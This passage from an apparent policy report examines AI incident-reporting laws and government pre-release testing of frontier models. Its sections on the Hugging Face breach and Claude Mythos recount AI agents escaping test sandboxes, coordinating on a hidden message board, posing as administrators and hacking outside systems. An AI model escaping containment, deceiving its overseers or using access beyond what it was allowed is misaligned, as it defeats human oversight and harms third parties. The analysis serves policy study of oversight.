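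Access also doesn't guarantee a useful result. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and extra safeguards could hide some of what the model can do. The Next Web notes that ENISA is a small agency and that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36 people. Even a prompt and thorough test of GPT-6 Astra would have come after its release, too late to give European governments advance warning of its capabilities.

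## Incident reporting under state laws in California, New York and Illinois

California already had an incident-reporting law when models from OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the state office that receives incident reports concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027 and define a critical safety incident in the same words.

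### Who must report, and to whom

California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It puts extra duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but only large ones face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

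New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. An early comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a test based on spending more than $100 million on compute and a definition of critical harm that began at 100 deaths. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The attorney general and a new state office will share enforcement, and private citizens can't sue.

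Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. According to Wilson Sonsini, the law largely copies the other two but is the first to require large developers to hire independent auditors.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions |
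| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois has the same rule, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The first official to hear of the most urgent incidents may therefore be a police employee with no expertise in AI.

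### Four kinds of incident

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

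The definition of catastrophic risk makes the second category even narrower than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

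The first three categories all require harm, so they give little early warning. In the Halden example, the EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days of the company noticing the theft of its weights, but California wouldn't require one until somebody was hurt. If the first attack on 16 April injured a plant worker and Halden learned of it that day, the usual deadline would be 1 May. The 24-hour rule could shorten this if more attacks seemed imminent, but read literally, it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident, which excludes a theft that endangers people but hasn't yet injured anyone.

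The incident also has to involve a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models trained on less than 10^26 operations, even if they have other models above that threshold. By the figures Anthropic's Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, this would exclude most of the Claude models released that year. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that one of the company's security incidents had involved a model below the frontier, and asked whether the threshold was right (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

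California's legislature found in SB 53 that timely incident reports let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But a developer that discovers such a capability in a test does not have to report it as an incident if no harm has occurred.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

One other part of SB 53 does cover unreleased models before anyone gets hurt. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out a similar duty under New York's law.

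Officials could learn from a good summary that a company's staff were using a model far stronger than anything on sale. But the company decides how deep the assessment behind that summary goes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess internal risks, so a company can't skip the assessment, but it can do it superficially. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes the general point that a duty triggered by a risk assessment rewards companies for assessing less, unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

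### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its production systems earlier that week. It said an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from end to end, but didn't say whose system it was.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well two models could hack. The models ran without their usual safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and never intended to release. The agents escaped this environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test,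 and broke in to look for them. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board where they could cooperate, and that 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that the company had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents begin leaving one another messages on an internal software service |
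| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of the internal service; OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
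| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A further alert at OpenAI, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

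The entry for 17 July is the most telling because it shows that OpenAI's security staff were worried about the breach but apparently hadn't considered that their own models might be responsible. They discovered the connection three days later, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

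That discovery came 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. So people inside the company had seen the warning signs, but the information hadn't reached people senior enough. In the Halden example, the same problem arises in government, between the testing body and senior officials, whereas here it occurred before any government was involved.

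A reporting deadline would have done little to shorten this delay. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. OpenAI published on 21 July, before both deadlines. If a law had also covered control failures that cause no harm, and its 72-hour clock had started with the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise that the alert was worth reporting, and at the time they didn't think it was worth stopping the test.

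The quarterly summaries might not have helped either. If OpenAI filed at the end of each quarter, one summary would have been due three days after the June alert, but a summary of catastrophic risk probably wouldn't have included a problem that the on-call staff considered tolerable. The next would have been due on 30 September, ten weeks after the breach became public.

### The fourth category, element by element

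The breach caused no deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing within days of the disclosure, found each of that category's elements uncertain.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents did subvert controls, but whether they deceived OpenAI is harder to settle, because deception usually implies an intention to mislead. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to finish their task, and that nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August report somewhat strengthens the case for deception, since it describes agents posing as authorised administrators to OpenAI's software. A lawyer could argue that this deceived the developer's systems,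 though another could reply that it was ordinary hacking, which the legislature could have named if it had meant to include it.

The second element is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the text better. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets in a closed environment. Some of the earlier misconduct in May also took place during training, when no evaluation was under way.

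The exclusion fits another case better. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further and reached the wider internet. Because the escape was the test, Anthropic could treat at least that part as excluded, even though it revealed a good deal about what the model could do.

The last element, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Better hacking skills make a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with limited financial harm is far less severe than 50 deaths. But OpenAI later called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" and warned other companies to expect worse attacks soon, which comes close to admitting that the risk had materially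 increased. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase, so this element could be disputed for a long time.

The state sided with the narrow reading. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, said OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" but didn't say which element was missing. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to give a legal classification until the company had finished its investigation.

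Arnold and Llerena's broader objection seems right whichever reading a court adopts. A developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether it must report. Officials would need the report to judge those questions themselves. A company that is honestly unsure can reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to report.

### What voluntary disclosure achieved

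Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong. He had worked with the governor on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, and he didn't consider the work finished. That is a fair defence, since a stricter predecessor had been vetoed. OpenAI also published the facts anyway, in far more detail than the law would have required. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, thought the company's promised account would probably be more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

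Guru told the hearing that OpenAI's public disclosure also led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs, and that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. A confidential report to Cal OES might not have prompted that review.

But OpenAI disclosed its role only after the victim had detected the attack and announced it. The events of May and June had no outside victim to announce them, and they became public only with the August report. It is unclear whether the public or the state would ever have learned of the agents' 26 June takeover of OpenAI's own software service if the agents had stopped there. KQED asks how often other developers have had models escape and chosen not to mention it, a question nobody in government can answer from the reports the law requires.

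OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

### No public count of reports

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Snow gave no number but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information. Snow had acknowledged earlier that knowledge of the summer's incidents came from voluntary public disclosures. Bauer-Kahan was also unsure whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and said it was well known when the bill passed that no company met its thresholds.

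The portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how developers and the public can submit reports but doesn't give the number received. In August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing on AI incidents. The first official figures should arrive in January 2027, when the law requires Cal OES to start publishing an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information.

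That report will cover only the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. The law doesn't require the report to count the summaries of internal risk, which are probably more numerous. Because there are so few large developers, even aggregated information could identify the company behind an incident, so officials may have to keep it vague. A count of zero could mean either a safe year or one in which every incident resembled the Hugging Face breach.

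### From Sacramento to Washington

Now that the federal reporting duty is gone, these state filings are the closest thing American law has to a regular report on unreleased models. They would be a poor substitute for federal visibility, partly because of who is allowed to see them.

SB 53 allows but doesn't require Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports to the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. An official worried about leaks could take this as a reason to withhold a report, although the incident's risk to national security would often be the best reason to send it.

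The internal-use summaries face a stricter rule. Cal OES must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know", and the clause that allows reports to be sent to the federal government mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries. A federal analyst might count as someone with a need to know, but a cautious state lawyer would probably advise against relying on that interpretation. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the summaries are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security. In their example, news of a surprising advance in automated AI research could stay inside a state agency in Illinois.

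Staffing is another difficulty. Cal OES handles earthquakes and fires as well as cyberattacks, and its cybersecurity centre, which runs the reporting portal, also helps protect more than 1,300 water districts. In August, seven months after the law took effect, Snow said the centre was still establishing procedures for responding to serious AI reports. In New York, the body receiving reports will be part of a financial regulator. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security questions. Federal agencies can share classified evidence about a model's capabilities only with state officials who have clearances, so a state analyst may have to judge a report without the facts that would make it alarming.

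Snow did describe regular contact with federal bodies, including the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. These are good partners for an ordinary hacking case, but Snow didn't list CAISI, which has the staff to work out what a new model can do. Lindsay said OpenAI had already begun sharing its lessons from the breach with CAISI directly, and with Britain's AISI, so the federal testers learned about this breach without a state filing.

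Even if a report reached the right federal office, it might contain little useful information. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York's requires the same. OpenAI could have met that standard in a paragraph, while its voluntary report runs to more than 30 pages. Arnold and Llerena, drawing partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, list what analysts wanted to know in July: how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the prompts had pushed the models towards cheating, and how much effort it took to stop them. Officials would need those answers to distinguish a capability jump from a poorly secured test environment, and none of the form's four items would provide them.

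*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the state's new office can write rules, so New York may be able to require fuller accounts of incidents. California's SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power. In Illinois, auditors will check compliance annually, and their reports will go to the state within 30 days of the developer receiving them, but annual audits are a slow way to learn about a model.

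### Federal preemption

The state laws may not last in their present form. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The order can't itself repeal state laws, so its effect depends on lawsuits, federal funding and Congress. The pending FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules.

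SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If an intelligence agency bought early access to a model on condition that the developer kept the model's abilities secret, the developer could argue that it didn't have to report them to California. Among federal officials, only those in the contracting agency would then know about the model.

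Preemption would not necessarily reduce what Washington learns. The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports straight to national officials. Cal OES can already accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if that rule is at least as strict, even if it requires no report to California. Federal agencies would then hear first, and Cal OES would depend on them for news about companies in California. If Congress or the courts removed the state reporting duties and no federal duty replaced them, federal and state officials would have to rely on what developers chose to tell them.

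## Government testing of models before release

Government evaluators who test a model before release may find capabilities that the developer missed or left out of its reports. They can also catch developers exaggerating what a model can do. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* thinks the government should be able to evaluate models itself, because frontier developers have good reasons to raise alarms but also make money by talking up their models.

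Since August 2026 the European Commission has had legal powers to evaluate models. American and British testers need the developer's consent.

### What happens in a test

The US AI Safety Institute (CAISI since 2025), part of the federal standards agency NIST, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement mentions no minimum period of access, so a company could perhaps comply by offering only a few days.

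CAISI later renegotiated both agreements, and in May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had averaged about two a month since the first agreements, but the total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were.

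The developer chooses which version to give officials. If it supplies an early version and then keeps training, the model it releases may be stronger than the one they tested. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, so tests of the ordinary version mostly measure how well its refusals work. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which let testers estimate what someone who stole the weights could do.

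CAISI concentrates on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI took the new name in that title in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is still building some of its tools. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI. In late November, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, or how much a model improves people's performance at a task (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

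The results reach officials outside the Commerce Department, where CAISI is based. Evaluators from other agencies can join a test, some of the work can take place in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce brings together national security experts from across the government. An expert on the taskforce still has to persuade a superior that a finding matters.

### Published results

The American and British institutes published the results of two joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024. The first examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of the American team's 40 publicly available hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. In a different set used by the British team, it solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, compared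 with 29% for the best other model.

One team found a slight fall and the other a modest rise. The difference in the American test was a single challenge, with 13 solved instead of 14. A test of that size can reveal a jump but can't reliably detect a small improvement.

The second test covered OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 (45%) of the American team's 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. Three problems are weak evidence, but they were in the field in which OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries two years later.

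Neither publication gives the number of days the institutes had access. The institutes said only that they had limited time and finite resources, and that longer tests might have led to broader findings. They published the results four weeks after the release of the upgraded Sonnet and 13 days after the release of o1. Officials knew the results before the public did because they had tested the models before release.

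By 2026 the tests were much harder. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. The test was an attack on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. As in the earlier example of a 50-step break-in, the improvement looks less abrupt when measured by steps than by complete break-ins. AISI cautioned that its network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how Mythos would do against a well-guarded company.

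AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI does. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden judge in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that Britain's approach gives the government a more institutionalised role in testing than the American one. Funding probably explains part of the difference. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

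### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier version in May. The final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The order gives the leading role to the NSA. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the NSA and several departments to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold on it. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

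- ask whether a model still under development qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, plans to give its model to partners on 1 June and to everyone on 1 August. Officials could have it from 2 May, three months before the public. That would give them a useful head start on other companies and on criminals who wait for a public release. But 2 May is almost six weeks after Halden found the dangerous skill in its own tests and, in the case where an intruder steals the weights, more than two weeks after the attacks begin.

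The phrase "up to" also makes 30 days the maximum. A developer that offered three days would be within the order's terms.

Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions, and lets the NSA test for skills that matter against real systems without publishing a list of weak points. Skadden's lawyers advise developers to start obtaining security clearances, because company staff will need them to discuss the results. But under the order, the NSA can test a model only if the developer chooses to provide access.

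Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it significant that an intelligence agency will lead evaluations of commercial AI. This makes sense for hacking, since few other offices could tell whether a model's new technique threatens a military network. The order doesn't name CAISI, though it requires consulting NIST's director. The Commerce Department declined to explain the omission to Axios.

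The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with broader safety concerns in the background.

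Even when testers have access to a model, the agencies that defend government networks may not. CISA, which protects civilian federal networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, nine weeks after the announcement, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A week later, the White House still hadn't set clear rules for how CISA should use it.

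### The unpublished framework

The benchmark and framework were due by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration did not publish the framework. Four days after the deadline, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were attacking the approach as "ad-hoc".

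In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump that a system for reviewing frontier models must be public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). That month the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the testing framework, reached an agreement with the government. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

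It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, along with anything a company reveals about an unreleased model. Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend, because outsiders then can't tell which developers take part, how long officials usually get to test a model, or whom the NSA tells when a model crosses the threshold. Congress would want to know these things before deciding whether a voluntary system is enough.

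The best-known case of government influence over a release came before the framework was due. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A version was already on sale when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, so officials must have made the request before then. They therefore knew about the model before most customers did. It isn't public what they had learned from it or from whom.

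### Is it a licence?

The White House maintains that the system is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), likewise says that companies "may" assess their models against the benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. They might not have done so if they had read it as a licensing law.

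According to Lawfare's analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its best models for almost three weeks will hesitate to refuse an official's request. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the pre-release reviews and the list of trusted partners could become de facto requirements. Skadden's lawyers note that the order doesn't penalize companies for staying out, but that those that do may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

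The White House is right about the order itself, which gives no official the power to refuse a release. But Lawfare's reading fits the events of the summer better, because the administration has shown that it can stop a release by other legal means, so its requests carry weight. An ordinary licensing system, however, would also give companies published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal, none of which they have here.

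The pressure has mixed effects on early warning. It makes a large developer with federal contracts more likely to let testers in. But it also gives a developer a reason to show officials a model as late as possible, or to keep the most alarming version inside the company, if showing it might lead to restrictions. A developer could expect worse treatment for hiding a model, but only if officials found out. Other critics, including Senator Mark Warner, have the opposite worry, that a voluntary system is too weak for models this dangerous. Warner wants to make such reviews mandatory.

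### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later statements) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

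The accord calls for four layers of control inside each company, set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including hacking, biological and chemical risks |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
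| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the rest, receive their reports and make sure problems get fixed |

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it could detect a capability jump months before release. The auditors judge the company's controls, and a good auditor might notice that its hacking tests are too easy or that nobody runs them between releases. This would be valuable because weak elicitation often hides what a model can do. But an auditor who confirms that the controls work may not have measured the model's capabilities.

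None of the four layers reports to the government. The internal teams and the external auditor report to the board committee, and the accord gives no official the right to see their findings. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says legislation may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

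The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before there is much to check, because the minimum standards are due a month after the hiring deadline.

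The five dated commitments don't include sending findings to the government either. Officials may still learn of them, since a company can volunteer an audit report and the task force could ask for one at its next meeting. As of early November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. Reports from the audits that Illinois requires from 2027, however, will go to the state.

### How much warning testing gives

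Testing gives better evidence than any other channel because officials see the model perform. Its main weakness as a warning is that it comes late. Formal testing arrangements are tied to a release, so testers usually start after the company has finished most of its own evaluations. If they confirm what the company already suspects, T1 has long passed. Testing can still give useful warning when the developer releases in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or when testers find a skill that the company missed.

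Testers also mostly find the capabilities they test for. The NSA's benchmark covers hacking, and CAISI's stated remit includes hacking, biology and chemistry and allows for other areas. Automated AI research isn't among CAISI's listed examples, although a sudden improvement there could speed up progress in every other area.

CAISI lost one director within days of his hiring in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head has been filling in since. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is also small for this work. ARC Prize's adapted runs of GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle games cost at least $17,000 each, so CAISI could afford fewer than 600 such runs a year even if it spent its whole budget on them. Developers can help by supplying free access. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

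Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to suit the industry. The arrangement could also shorten the step from T2 to T3, since a finding would pass through fewer people before reaching someone who can act. Whether it helps depends on how the White House responds to unwelcome results, and there is little evidence of that so far.

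The public now sees less of those results. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after Hsiao's report, so the halt may mainly affect American models. Federal officials can read the classified version, so secrecy needn't delay them, but it does affect others who relied on published tests, such as state officials, water utilities and foreign governments.

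A model that its developer never plans to release may never undergo government testing. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and the executive order lets developers submit models that are still under development. But nothing requires them to do so, and the order's 30-day period has no starting point without a release. Even if every developer had fully followed the order, officials would have had no date for seeing the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

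## Private briefings, personal contacts and leaks

Even when no law or testing agreement requires a developer to show officials a model, someone at the company may decide to tell them about it. A private briefing doesn't depend on a compute threshold, a form or a deadline, and the company can explain in confidence what it would never put in a public filing. But the company also chooses when to hold the briefing, what to cover and which officials to tell.

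### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos would be unusually capable. For the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, and it gave them an early version on 24 February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, who tests what damage the company's models could do, tried Mythos that month. Within hours he had found ways to break into widely used systems, according to a Bloomberg feature quoted by Hot Air (2026), a conservative commentary site. His colleague Logan Graham warned Anthropic's executives that the model was a national security risk. T1 therefore came soon after staff got the model, perhaps within days.

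| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| March | Anthropic sues the Defense Department over a separate dispute |
| 26 March | Fortune reports on a leaked draft announcement |
| 29 March | Axios reports that Anthropic is privately warning top officials |
| About 31 March | Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent question technology chiefs about AI and cyberattacks |
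| By 7 April | Anthropic briefs CISA, CAISI and other agencies |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell meet bank chiefs |
| 17 April | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visits the White House |
| 7–8 May | Anthropic briefs federal agencies' chief information officers |
| Mid-May | Anthropic briefs members of the House Homeland Security Committee |

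The public first heard of Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement among close to 3,000 unpublished items in a publicly accessible store, because its publishing software made uploaded files public unless a user changed the setting. The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and laid out a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the private warnings to officials.

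Those warnings may have started well before the leak. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 April that the company had warned officials at least a month earlier, but the Axios story it cites, from 29 March, gives no starting date. Anthropic says that briefing the government was a "priority from the start". If "the start" means the first days after Carlini's tests, T2 came within a week or two of the first internal use, and at the latest it came 33 days after that use. Even 33 days is much faster than the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have required, since the same test results might not have been due until 15 May.

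The news then reached senior officials quickly. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent held their call a week before the release. Amodei and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies were on the call. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes Vance's concern to a White House briefing on Mythos but places the call later in April. CNBC's date seems more reliable because it had already reported the call by 10 April, though Vance may have held more than one. If CNBC is right, two of the government's most senior officials had at least a broad version of T3 about five weeks after Anthropic's staff first used the model.

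On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. They included the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many were already in Washington for another meeting. The banks heard the news from the officials who supervise them, but no earlier than the public did.

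Three days later, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic describes the restricted release as its own decision, based on its tests. Both accounts could be partly true, but a private conversation leaves no public record of who decided what.

### Briefed without the model

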